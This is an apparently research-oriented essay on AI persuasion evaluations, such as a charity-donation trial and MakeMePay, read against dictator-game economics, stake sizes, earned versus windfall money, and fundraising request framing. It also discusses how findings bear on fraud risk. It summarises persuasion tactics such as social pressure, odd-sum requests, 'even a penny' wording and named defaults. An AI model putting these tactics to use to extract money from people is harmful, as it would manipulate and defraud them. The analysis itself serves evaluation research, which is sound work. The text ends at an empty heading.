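*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* had 1,949 Americans split $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Unlike participants in the donation experiment, who could keep the £1, they could not keep the money. After the first split, they had a conversation with a language model that argued for the foundation, read a fixed message that a model had written, or had a control conversation. Then they made the split again.

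The conversation increased donations to the foundation by 45.9% compared with the control group, and the fixed message increased them by 28.7%. Because the fixed message had more than 60% of the conversation's effect, much of that effect seems to come from the case for the foundation itself, and a smaller part from the model's ability to answer what each person wrote. *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier abstract, appears to describe the same experiment, with 1,952 people and a 46.6% increase for the conversation.

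These percentages are increases relative to what the control group gave, so they are not comparable with the points in the donation experiment. An increase of 45.9% would be about 14 cents if the control group had given the foundation 30 cents, and about 23 cents if it had given 50 cents.

The target also faces a different choice in each task. When the whole dollar always goes to charity, the extraction rate is 100% in every group, and a persuader can change only where the money goes. The target gives up nothing personally. They may still resist, since any money moved to the foundation comes from a charity they chose and may feel loyal to. But the persuader never has to win over someone who would rather keep the dollar, and can succeed with a good argument about which charity does more with it.

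The researchers wanted to test the common view that charitable giving is emotional and so doesn't respond to evidence. Their result is good evidence against that view when people are choosing between charities, but we can infer much less from it about whether evidence gets people to give away money they could keep.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both kinds of choice. AI conversations raised giving from participants' own bonuses by 4.9 points, and raised the share of participants who left an already promised donation with the assigned organisation by 11.3 points. These effects aren't directly comparable because the first is a change in the amount given and the second is a change in the share of people, so they don't show that redirecting a donation is twice as easy as getting people to give their own money.

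Both choices have harmful counterparts. An investment scammer has to persuade people to hand over savings they meant to keep. An invoice fraudster only has to redirect a payment that a company already owes, by convincing a clerk that a supplier has changed its bank account. The clerk loses no personal money and may feel no reluctance to pay. A model that did well with the Against Malaria Foundation would have shown a skill closer to redirecting a payment, although it used honest arguments.

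## Why people give when nobody persuades them

Some people give part of a bonus to charity without any persuasion, which is why the donation experiment needed a control group. Economists have studied unprompted giving since the 1980s with the dictator game. One person, the "dictator", receives some money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. The recipient is usually a stranger the dictator never meets, so a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing.

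*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and that the average gift is about 20% of the endowment. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found a higher average of about 28%, with about 36% of people giving nothing.

The best extraction rate in OpenAI's February 2025 results for MakeMePay was 21%. People hand over about that much, or more, to strangers who haven't asked, which makes the figure less alarming, even though pretend money from a simulated target isn't comparable with real gifts.

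How much people give depends heavily on the recipient. Engel found that dictators give considerably more when the recipient seems deserving. Eckel and Grossman (1996) replaced the anonymous student with the American Red Cross, and the average gift roughly tripled, from about 10% of the endowment to about 30%. Crumpler and Grossman report in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* that gifts to charities averaged 30–50% in this and similar experiments. In a meta-analysis, *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) also link higher giving to charity recipients and to money that participants did not earn.

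Participants in the donation experiment could give money they hadn't earned to a well-known charity, so baseline giving was probably much higher than it would have been if the persuader had asked for the money for itself.

### A model of the giver

In the simplest economic model, donors care only about results, such as how many children a charity feeds. A donor like this doesn't mind who pays. If the government gives the charity another £1, she can cut her own gift by £1 and be just as satisfied. The economist James Andreoni argued in 1989 and 1990 that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called "warm glow". Crumpler and Grossman write his model as

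U = u(x, G + g, g)

where U is the donor's utility (how well off she is by her own lights), x is the money she keeps, G is what everyone else gives and g is her own gift. Her gift appears twice because it adds to the charity's total and also pleases her directly.

When somebody asks for money, the donor may have a further motive, which is to avoid the discomfort of refusing. An invented example with a £1 endowment shows how these motives combine. Measure everything in pence and let

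U = (100 − g) + b × (G + g) + 2w√g − D

Here b is the value she puts on a penny reaching the charity, compared with a penny in her pocket, and w is the strength of the warm glow. Because of the square root, each extra penny adds less glow than the one before. D is the discomfort of giving less than somebody asked for, and is zero if nobody asked or if she gives the full amount.

With no request, her best gift is (w / (1 − b))². If b is 0.4 and w is 3, she gives 25p. Three persuaders could each get 36p from her by changing a different part of the model:

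| What the persuader changes | Before | After | New gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much good she thinks a penny does (b) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 36p |
| How good giving feels (w) | 3 | 3.6 | 36p |
| Discomfort of refusing a request for 36p (D) | 0 | 1 | 36p |

In the last row, a penny's worth of awkwardness raises her gift by 11p because she only slightly prefers giving 25p to giving 36p. Leaving aside what other people give, her utility is 115 if she gives 25p unasked and 114.4 if she gives 36p. The larger gift costs her an extra 11p but also brings more good and more glow, so she is only 0.6 worse off. Slight social pressure can therefore change a gift considerably when the giver has only a weak preference between several amounts.

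A monetary transfer task would record 36p for all three persuaders, although the one who used pressure has left her slightly worse off than if nobody had asked.

Some people seem to prefer not being asked. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* (2014) describes several studies in which participants paid a small fee to leave the game before deciding. If the endowment is $10 and the fee is $1, a person who leaves keeps $9. She could have stayed and kept all $10, or given the recipient $1 and kept the same $9. Leaving makes sense only if she is willing to pay to avoid the decision or to keep the recipient from learning about it.

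### How much of giving is warm glow

Crumpler and Grossman designed an experiment in which students' gifts could not benefit the charity. They gave 144 university students $10 each ($15 in one session) and asked each to choose a charity. The researchers guaranteed that the charity would receive a fixed sum equal to the student's endowment, and they reduced their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar the student gave. Someone who cared only about the charity therefore had no reason to give. About 57% gave anyway, and the average gift was 20% of the endowment.

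If charities usually receive 30–50% in such games, 20% would be between two-fifths and two-thirds of normal giving. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and charities. Some students may also have misunderstood the rule, although Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz in later sessions to make it clear. Others may have given to save the researchers money, which would be altruism towards a different recipient.

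Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) varied how much funding a charity already had and found evidence that people give both because they care about the result and because giving feels good, which is known as warm glow. People tend to cut their own gifts when outside funding rises, but in this study they cut them less when the charity's total was already high. A mix of the two motives predicts this, because concern for the result weakens as the charity's needs are met, while the warm glow remains. A gift of 20p to an organisation as large as Save the Children may therefore be motivated more by warm glow than the same gift to a tiny charity.

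In the donation experiment, the AI system's facts about what a donation achieves look like an attempt to raise b, but they could also raise w, because a gift may feel better when the donor can picture what it buys. An AI trial could separate these effects by using Crumpler and Grossman's design and telling half of the targets, before they decide, that the charity will receive the same sum however much they give. A wish to do the charity more good could not explain any treatment effect in that half.

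### What happens when people can also take

List tested whether dictators give because they like sharing or because the game offers them little else to do. He gave each player $5 and each dictator another $5. In the standard version, dictators could pass up to $5 to the other player. In two other versions they could also take money from that player, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other.

| Dictator's options | Share who give | Average transfer |
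|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |

The negative figure means that dictators took money on average. Under standard models of generosity, the extra options should not have stopped anyone from giving. Suppose a dictator passes $1 because she prefers that split to keeping everything. Taking $1 would move her further from the split she prefers, so she should still pass $1. Only people who were already giving nothing should want to take. About 71% should therefore have continued to give, but half of them seem to have stopped once they could take just $1.

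The samples were small, with 24 dictators in the standard version and about 50 in each of the others, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But Bardsley (2008) had already found a similar pattern when he let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's meta-study reported no statistically significant effect of taking options. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed it and found that this result depended on how Engel had coded those experiments. When they changed the coding, taking options clearly reduced giving.

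List suggests that people infer from their options how they are expected to behave. In the standard game, passing nothing is the most selfish choice, and the researcher who has just handed over the money is asking whether the dictator would like to share it. When the dictator can also take money from the other player, passing nothing looks moderate.

The donation experiment also didn't let participants take money from Save the Children, so keeping the whole bonus was the most selfish thing they could do. Some of them may have given a few pence just to avoid that choice. The control group had the same options, so subtracting its average donation removes this part of baseline giving. But a persuader could also strengthen the desire to avoid that choice, since keeping everything may look worse after a ten-minute explanation of what the money could do. The treatment effect would include any extra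 giving this caused, and the effect might shrink if the options changed.

### Whether the game still measures generosity

People who defend the dictator game as a measure of concern for others can point to List's own data. In the version where dictators could take up to $5, at least half took less than that. List concludes that people do have social preferences (they care about more than their own payoff), but not in the form that the usual models assume. A sceptic could answer that a dictator who takes $4.50 instead of $5 pays only 50 cents to feel less than completely selfish. Wanting to feel that way would still be a motive other than money, though it has little to do with the other player's welfare.

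Another defence is that not taking can be a way of giving. Someone who could take $5 but doesn't has given up $5, and may feel that she has been generous enough. On this view, her preferences are the same in every version of the task, and only the point from which she measures generosity changes.

*Taking games* (Flage, 2025) offers some support for this defence. It is a meta-analysis of 39 experiments in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators left recipients with about 35.5% of the money in these games, compared with 27.5% when the choice was about giving, so people are evidently reluctant to take. These games describe the decision differently, whereas List's change added a worse option. The defence is reasonable, but if generosity depends on the starting point people compare against, the amount they give in one game does not reveal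 a fixed trait that will produce the same amount elsewhere.

Livingston and Rasulmukhamedov (2023), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games When the Recipient is a Charity*, repeated List's comparison with both anonymous people and charities as recipients. Letting participants take money as well as give it substantially reduced gifts to anonymous people, as before, but giving to a charity stayed much the same. List's challenge therefore applies less to a gift to Save the Children than to a payment to a stranger. It would matter most for a human version of MakeMePay, in which an unknown person asks for money and has no obvious claim to it.

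### Choosing not to know

People also give less when they can avoid finding out how their choice affects someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang showed this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* with a simple version of the dictator game. Option A pays the decision-maker $6 and option B pays $5. The other player gets either $1 or $5, but the decision-maker doesn't know which option gives that player more.

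A decision-maker chooses between options A and B without initially knowing how they affect the other player. In one case, A leaves the other player with $1 and B gives that player $5, so the decision-maker can give up $1 to make the other player $4 better off. In the other case, A is better for both of them. A free click reveals which case applies. A person who wanted a fair result would click, but 44% chose without looking. Choices were also significantly less generous than when people knew the consequences from the start. "Moral wiggle room" is the excuse that ignorance provides. Someone who picks A without looking can tell herself that it might have been better for both players.

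The finding has held up fairly well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original study, confirmed it with stricter anonymity. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant.

But the rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies, and not all of this ignorance is strategic. Some people don't pay attention, and others stick with whatever the screen shows them first. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look. Grossman and Hua also report that some studies, including one on donations, found no effect, although others replicated the result with gifts to charity.

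A persuasive chat takes away much of this wiggle room. Someone who would rather not think about what £1 could do for a sick child has to read about it before deciding. Part of the AI system's effect may therefore come from making people read this information, and a leaflet they had to read could do the same. That part of the effect would shrink outside a paid study, where people can close the window.

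### Why the same persuader gets different scores

Baseline giving affects a persuader's score even when a study has a control group. Suppose each person has an inclination to give, which combines all the motives in the model. People give if it is above zero and keep the money if it is below. A persuader raises everyone's inclination by the same amount, δ. The only people who change their decision are those who started just below zero:

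treatment effect on the share who give = P(−δ < inclination ≤ 0)

Three invented populations differ only in their average inclination, which is −1.5, 0 or 1.5. In each, inclination follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the persuader raises it by 0.5.

| Population | Give without persuasion | Give after persuasion | Treatment effect | Non-givers converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
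| Reluctant | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points | 10% |
| Divided | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 38% |
| Generous | 93.3% | 97.7% | 4.4 points | 66% |

The persuader did the same thing to everyone. A study without a control group would report that 97.7% gave in the generous population and 15.9% in the reluctant one, and its readers might conclude that the persuader was six times as effective with generous people. A control group corrects that mistake by showing that the treatment effect is smallest in the generous population. But the effect is still more than four times as large in the divided population as in the generous one, because many more people there were close to giving. Dividing by the number of people left to convert, as in the last column, doesn't remove the differences between populations either, and it makes the generous population look the easiest to persuade because most of its few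 non-givers were close to giving.

High baseline giving also hides differences between persuaders. Suppose a better persuader adds 1 to everyone's inclination to give, while a weaker one adds 0.5. In the divided population, 84.1% would give to the better persuader, 15 points more than to the weaker one. In the generous population, 99.4% would give, only 1.7 points more. A study would need a far larger sample to detect this smaller difference. The $2 charity task is an example of this ceiling effect, since nearly all of its simulated donors gave.

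The amount people can give is also capped. If, hypothetically, a third of participants in the donation experiment would have given their full £1 bonus anyway, persuasion could not have raised their gifts. The AI system's average effect of 21.3p would then come entirely from the other two-thirds, at an average of about 32p each. A larger bonus might have revealed a larger effect, or shown that few people wanted to give more than £1.

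Persuaders can still be compared fairly within one population. If two of them work in the same way and meet similar people, the one that adds more to people's inclination to give should raise more money, whatever the baseline. But if one relies on facts and the other on the awkwardness of refusing, the first will do best among people who doubt that a gift does any good and the second among people who hate to refuse, so their ranking could reverse from one population to the next. Researchers could make results easier to compare by publishing the full spread of gifts in the control group, including how many people gave nothing and how many gave everything.

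## How much money is at stake, and whose it is

Participants in the donation experiment could lose at most £1, which the researchers had given them. Most AI persuasion tasks use either a small windfall like this or hypothetical money. Economists have studied how giving changes when the sum is larger, when the money is hypothetical, and when people have earned it. Their results show that a £1 task is weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade people to give up large sums of their own money.

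### Larger endowments

The model donor in the previous section gives 25p of her £1. If she held £100, the model would still predict a gift of 25p, because nothing in it makes giving more attractive to someone with more money. Her share would fall from 25% to 0.25%. But real people in dictator games give much more money when they hold more, and the share they give falls only slightly.

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes, with 3,233 participants. It excluded experiments with earned or hypothetical money. Dictators gave a smaller share when the stake was larger, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of gifts is about 23% of the endowment, the share fell by about three percentage points, for example from 30% to 27%.

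The fall was larger in studies with a wider gap between stakes. The fitted line for dictator games is

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake ÷ low stake)

where d is the fall in standard deviations. A hundredfold increase gives 0.44, or about ten percentage points on the same assumption. But this line has little data at its far end. Only two of the dictator-game comparisons used a hundredfold increase, each with 45 people, and one showed a very large fall while the other showed none. The typical "high" stake was just $20.

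Small samples also explain some of the disagreement between individual studies. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005), in *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments*, gave American college students $10 or $100 to divide. The dictators gave 33% of the $10 and 25% of the $100. Because the difference was not statistically significant, the researchers concluded that stakes had no effect. With about 20 dictators per group, however, the 95% interval runs from a rise of roughly 7 percentage points to a fall of roughly 23, so the data are consistent with either no change or a fall of more than half.

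Hopp's *High Incentives without High Cost* reports a much larger German experiment in which 708 adults from households with modest incomes divided either €10 or €100. They gave about 40% in both cases, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. But Hopp paid out the decisions of only a randomly chosen fifth of the dictators, so each €100 was a one-in-five chance of €100. People may be more generous with money they will probably never receive.

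The shares may also be stable because people follow a rule of thumb. In Hopp's experiment, 42% of dictators gave exactly half. Equal division is an obvious rule when two strangers share an unexpected sum of any size, but a less obvious one for giving to Save the Children. Donors to charities may think in amounts, such as £5 or £20. If so, the share they give would fall much faster as the endowment grew.

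Some of the highest stakes come from the ultimatum game, a relative of the dictator game in which the recipient can reject the proposed division, leaving both players with nothing. Larney and colleagues found almost no effect of stakes on offers in this game (0.02 standard deviations), perhaps because proposers fear rejection more when they have more to lose. Andersen and colleagues (2011) did find lower offers at high stakes. They ran the game in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 200 days' wages.

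Offers in the ultimatum game reflect both generosity and fear of rejection, so they are a poor guide to donations. Responders' choices are more informative, because rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to make a point. In the studies that Carpenter and colleagues reviewed, responders tended to accept smaller shares as the stakes rose. Someone might turn down 20p out of £1 in protest, but few people would turn down a month's pay. A persuader who relies on principle or on the awkwardness of saying no might also have less influence when more money is at stake.

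### Real and pretend money

The $100 in MakeMePay is pretend, while the £1 in the donation experiment was real. That difference may matter less than it seems, because people appear to treat very small real sums much like pretend ones.

The best recent evidence comes from Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 with an anonymous stranger. A third of them would receive the money, a third had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and a third were told that the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave about 42% on average. The researchers then repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people:

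| Payment | Average share given, £5 |
|---|---|
| Certain | 31.4% |
| One-in-ten chance | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | 41.1% |

With £5, people gave about ten points less when the payment was certain. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that £1 is too small for people to treat as real money. But the two experiments were four years apart, and the second group was older and included fewer women, so the size of the sum may not be the only reason for the change.

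An earlier online study by Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) did find that people were less generous with real stakes of $1 than with hypothetical ones. But it split 756 people across four games and two payment conditions, so only about 95 played each version of the dictator game. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had about 400 in each of their £1 groups. I give the larger study more weight, though a £1 bonus may feel real to some groups and not to others.

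Participants also don't always believe what researchers tell them about payment. In a third experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Fewer than 30% of those told that payments were hypothetical were sure that nobody would be paid. Even when the instructions stated outright that the money was not real, about 30% thought there was some chance of payment. This confusion would reduce any measured difference between real and hypothetical money, so the true gap at £5 could be wider than ten points.

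AI researchers have also used pretend money in studies with people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short lesson on how language models work helps people resist persuasion. Some of their 274 participants then did a version of MakeMePay adapted for people, in which ChatGPT-4o asked for up to $100 without naming a particular cause. The researchers told participants that they would not lose real money but asked them to act as if the money were real.

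Among people who had watched a video on the history of AI instead of taking the lesson, 32.4% agreed to pay. Fan and colleagues contrast this with the 57% that OpenAI reported with a simulated target, and conclude that tests between models may overstate how easily people are persuaded. However, the persuaders were different, as OpenAI's 57% was for GPT-4.5. The results are also closer when measured by the amount of money given. The people who paid gave an average of $60.82, or about $20 per participant, which is an extraction rate of 20%. The highest rate in OpenAI's February 2025 results was 21%.

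People paid less often than GPT-4o did, but those who paid gave a lot. The average comes from very few payers (about 14 if the groups were equal in size), and it is hard to believe that a third of people would give a chatbot $61 of their own money for no stated reason. Testing on people does not make the results realistic if the money is still pretend.

### Windfalls and earnings

People are also less generous with money they have worked for. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had students earn their money by answering exam questions before they divided it. Most of these dictators gave nothing. When the researchers also couldn't tell who had given what, nearly all the dictators gave nothing.

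Whether people earned the money seems to affect their giving much more than the amount does. Making a windfall ten times larger lowers the share people give by a few percentage points, while having them earn the money can almost eliminate giving to a stranger. A charity would probably receive more than a stranger in this case too.

It isn't always clear whether the money in an AI task counts as earned. A £1 bonus on top of normal pay is close to a windfall. In the 2020 chatbot study by Shi and colleagues, participants donated from their $2 pay, so they were giving up wages. Some participants in the newer trials may also see their bonus as wages, particularly if they do surveys for a living.

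Control groups don't correct for the use of windfall money, because the treatment effect depends on how much people would have given anyway. The same conversation might persuade fewer people to give earned money, or more if people with windfalls were already giving as much as they wanted to. Nobody seems to have tested the same AI persuader with both earned and unearned money.

### A trial that varied the bonus

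The dictator-game studies measure how stakes change giving, whereas an evaluator wants to know how stakes change the effect of persuasion. The first study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* has data on this because it randomly assigned participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Conversations with an AI system raised the average donation by 8p overall, or 4.9% of the bonus, and by 12p among people with a £2 or £4 bonus.

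A rough calculation gives the effect for the smaller bonuses. If equal numbers of people received each amount, the overall 8p is the average of 12p and 4p:

| Bonus | Average bonus | Extra donation | Extra donation ÷ average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 or £1 | £0.75 | about 4p | about 5% |
| £2 or £4 | £3.00 | 12p | 4% |
| All four | £1.88 | 8p | about 4% |

The figure in the last row is below the reported 4.9%, probably because the researchers averaged each person's percentage, which gives small bonuses as much weight as large ones. Dividing the average amounts instead gives more weight to the £4 bonuses.

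The persuader's effect therefore seems to have tripled in pence when the average bonus quadrupled, and fallen a little as a share, which is much closer to a constant share than to a constant amount. Some of the increase might come from the cap on gifts, though, because someone persuaded to give £1 could give only 50p if that was the whole bonus. The data are public, so anyone can replace these estimates with exact effects and confidence intervals for each of the four bonuses.

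It is tempting to extend this pattern to larger sums. Suppose the extra donation from an endowment of S pounds is

12p × (S ÷ 3)ᵉ

where e = 1 means that persuasion adds a constant share and e = 0 means that it adds a constant amount. The estimates in the table imply that e is about 0.79. For an endowment of £3,000, the formula then predicts an extra donation of about £29.

That prediction is too imprecise to be much use. The trial's figures are rounded to the nearest penny, so the 8p could be anywhere from 7.5p to 8.5p and the 12p anywhere from 11.5p to 12.5p. Within those limits, the prediction for £3,000 ranges from about £4.50 to £380. That range doesn't account for chance variation between the groups, and it assumes that one formula holds from 50p to £3,000.

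### From a bonus to someone's savings

Losses to fraud are far larger than any of these bonuses. Among people who reported losing money to fraud in 2024, the median loss was about $500, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which receives many reports of investment and business fraud, reported an average loss of about $19,000 for the same year. Even the $500 median is several hundred times the £1 in the donation experiment, and fraud victims lose their own money.

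The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that people in dictator games give similar shares of €10 and €100. If a persuader can get an extra 21p out of £1, perhaps it could get an extra £15 or so out of £100. I find this plausible for a £100 windfall and a good cause. It is much less plausible for thousands of pounds of savings, because the decision is different.

Someone deciding about £1 has little reason to think for long. With £5,000 at stake, they might wait until the next day, and the effect of the conversation would have to last that long. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for an effect on donations months later, but not the next day. The person might also ask a relative for advice, so the persuader's case would have to convince somebody who hadn't been in the chat. A large bank transfer can also involve security checks and a fraud warning, while giving away a survey bonus takes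 a few clicks.

Other differences favour the fraudster. Outside the laboratory, a persuader can lie, come back every day for weeks, start with a small request and build a relationship. The amount people give after a single honest conversation about a charity could therefore understate what an AI system might obtain.

Fraud can also be profitable even if it almost always fails. A persuader who got £5,000 from one person in every 1,000 and nothing from the rest would average £5 per person approached, far more than the 21p in the donation experiment. But an experiment with about 1,500 people in its AI group, like that one, would probably include only one or two such victims, so its average result would depend almost entirely on whether they happened to take part.

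### Learning more on a limited budget

Stakes stay low partly for ethical reasons. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a study in which a chatbot tries to persuade people to give away their savings. If researchers promised to return the money, participants would know the loss wasn't real, and hiding the plan to return it would be a deception that could cause real distress. Researchers therefore supply the money themselves, which protects participants but means that what they give away is a windfall.

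Cost also limits how much money an experiment can put at stake. The donation experiment had 2,888 participants, so its £1 bonuses cost at most £2,888. With £500 bonuses, the maximum would have been £1.44 million.

Researchers could still learn from more moderate stakes by randomly giving people £1 or £20, with a persuasion group and a control group for each amount. Suppose the persuader raises the average gift by 21 percentage points of the bonus at £1, and the researchers want to detect a fall in that effect to 14 points at £20. If gifts have a standard deviation of 35 points, they would need about 780 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about 3,100 people in total, only slightly more than the donation experiment had, and the bonuses would cost about £33,000.

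Earned bonuses would be cheaper to test. Everyone could receive £5, but half would first have to do twenty minutes of dull work for it. The other half could do the same work after receiving the money, for separate pay, so that the groups didn't differ in how tired they were. Comparing the treatment effects would show whether a persuader who is good at getting people to give away a windfall can also get them to give away money they earned.

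Researchers can also raise the stakes by offering a small chance of a large payout. If each participant has a one-in-100 chance of receiving £500, the average cost is £5 per person. Participants decide in advance how much they would give away, and the researchers carry out the decisions of those who win the draw. Hopp used a version of this method to offer €100.

The £5 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggests caution about random payment, because people with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave as generously as those with hypothetical money. Earlier laboratory experiments with students had found little difference between certain and random payment. The chance in the £5 experiment was worth only 50p on average, so people might take a chance of £500 more seriously. They might also dismiss it because they don't expect to win. Researchers could check by paying a small group for certain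 and comparing its gifts with everyone else's. They could also ask all participants, after the decision, how likely they had thought payment was.

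## How the wording of the request changes giving

A single sentence can change how much a charity request raises. In 1976, the psychologists Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder reported that adding "even a penny will help" to door-to-door requests for the American Cancer Society raised the share of people who gave from about 29% to 50%.

Researchers have since tested many other ways to frame a request, and some have held up much better than others. Language models learn from text that includes much fundraising copy, so a model could score well on a money task by using a line any fundraiser could have used.

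### How large the effects are

*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest overview, combining 21 systematic reviews that cover 1,339 studies and more than two million people. The average effect was r = 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.12), where r is the correlation between receiving the altered request and giving, and zero means the change made no difference.

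If about half of people give, an r of 0.08 means roughly 54% give with the change and 46% without it. If gifts from a £1 bonus have a standard deviation of 35p, the same r means about 6p more per person, close to the 6.6p that the canvassers added in the donation experiment. The comparison with the canvassers is loose, because the reviews mostly compare one request with another and include influences other than wording, such as being watched.

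The average also hides large differences:

| Change to the request | Outcome | r |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an odd sum, such as 17 cents | Share who give | 0.27 |
| "Even a penny will help" | Share who give | 0.22 |
| "Even a penny will help" | Gift size | −0.23 |
| One identified victim instead of many | Gift size | 0.13 |
| Matching offer, in laboratory games | Gift size | 0.08 (not significant) |
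| Large request first, then a smaller one | Share who give | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Describing gains instead of losses | Share who give | −0.01 (not significant) |

The odd sum seems to work because people refuse requests for spare change out of habit, and a request for 17 cents makes them stop and wonder why. But the largest experiment of this kind asked for $3, and Saeri and colleagues doubt that asking for $1,017 would do better than asking for $1,000. Most AI money tasks use sums small enough for the technique to work. A model that discovered the technique could use it to raise a lot from £1 bonuses but gain nothing from it when asking for someone's savings.

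Many of these figures are probably too high because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments than failed ones. Only 10 of the 21 reviews checked for this bias, according to the overview's *Supplementary File 1. Internal and external validity assessment for included reviews*.

### Asking, and asking for how much

Some of a persuader's effect may come from just asking. Andreoni and Rao (2011) had one person divide $10 with another and varied which of them could send a message. People gave more whenever the recipient could send one, and they gave least when only the person dividing the money could. A trial that uses a neutral chat as its control can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of persuasion, because the neutral chat contains no request.

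Across many later tests, "even a penny will help" has reliably raised the share of people who give, but its effect on the total raised is small at best, and smaller than Cialdini and Schroeder's result suggests. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (Bolkan and Rains, 2017) found that more people gave but the average gift was smaller, so the totals were similar. Another meta-analysis in Saeri and colleagues' overview, with 6,400 participants, found that the phrase increased the total slightly (by 0.15 standard deviations).

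Asking for "even a penny" works partly through embarrassment, since someone who refuses to give so little looks mean. Bolkan and Rains found support for this explanation and for the idea that the phrase makes the cause seem needier. Reeves, Macolini and Martin, in *Legitimizing Paltry Contributions*, compared requests for money on the spot with requests to post a donation later. The phrase increased giving on the spot, but almost nobody posted anything. An anonymous chat window may also weaken the embarrassment, and embarrassment seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4o so often paid when GPT-4.5 asked for "$2 or $3".

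Naming a larger sum doesn't necessarily raise more money. Altmann and colleagues (2019) varied the default amount on a German donation website. Whatever the default was, it became the most common gift. Total donations didn't change, because some people gave more than they otherwise would have and others gave less. A persuader that names a figure can therefore appear to get strong compliance without raising any extra money.

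Telling people what others gave can work as an unofficial suggestion. In an experiment described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *News About Small Gifts From Others Can Prod People to Give*, students who heard that other donors had given 50 cents were 61% more likely to give, while those who heard about $5 gifts were 40% less likely. But a newer review, covered in UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that messages about what most people give had much weaker effects, or none, when researchers tested them again.

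### The single identified victim

Fundraisers have long believed that a story about one named child raises more money than a statistic about millions. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the best-known test of this idea. Students who read about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave an average of $1.16, while students who read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, gave $2.83. When students were told about this tendency beforehand, gifts to Rokia fell to about the same level as gifts from students who read about the millions.

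Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the work and did not find the effect. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects, which had put the average at r = 0.05, and estimated r = 0.002 after correcting for publication bias.

That second result depends on a disputed method. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method pulls estimates towards zero, so an estimate near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the failed replication or explain why the largest studies in the meta-analysis also found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found an effect of 0.004. When researchers repeated a related experiment (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) with 1,835 Americans and imaginary money, neither the number of victims nor identifying them made a detectable difference.

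Saeri and colleagues nevertheless list focusing on individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise donations. Their searches ended in March 2021, before these failures, and the meta-analysis they relied on counted intentions to give as well as actual gifts, so the newer evidence deserves more weight. A single victim may still help in particular appeals, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model scored high because it told a story about one child.

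### Matching offers and the name of the game

In a matching offer, a wealthy donor promises to add, say, $1 for every $1 that other people give. Karlan and List (2007) tested this in letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity. The offer raised the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and the money raised per letter by 19%. Promising $2 or $3 for each dollar did no better than promising $1.

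On the scale in the table, that effect on the share who gave is only about 0.01, because so few people gave in either group. An effect that small still matters to a charity that sends 50,000 letters. The laboratory estimate of 0.08 is several times larger but could be due to chance, because it comes from only 18 comparisons. Matching is also not always the best use of a large gift. In Huck and Rasul (2011), donors to the Bavarian State Opera gave more of their own money when a large donation was announced than when the same money was used as a match.

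Both the request and the description of the task can affect what people do. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. About two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game.

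Dreber and colleagues (2013) looked for the same kind of effect in three large dictator-game experiments and found none, probably because a label works by telling players what to expect from each other. A player who hears "Wall Street" expects betrayal and betrays first, but a dictator can't be betrayed because the recipient makes no decision. Most money tasks also give the other party no chance to betray the giver, so their names probably matter little. A label could matter much more in a task where the target hopes to get something back, such as an investment.

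### Three sets of AI appeals

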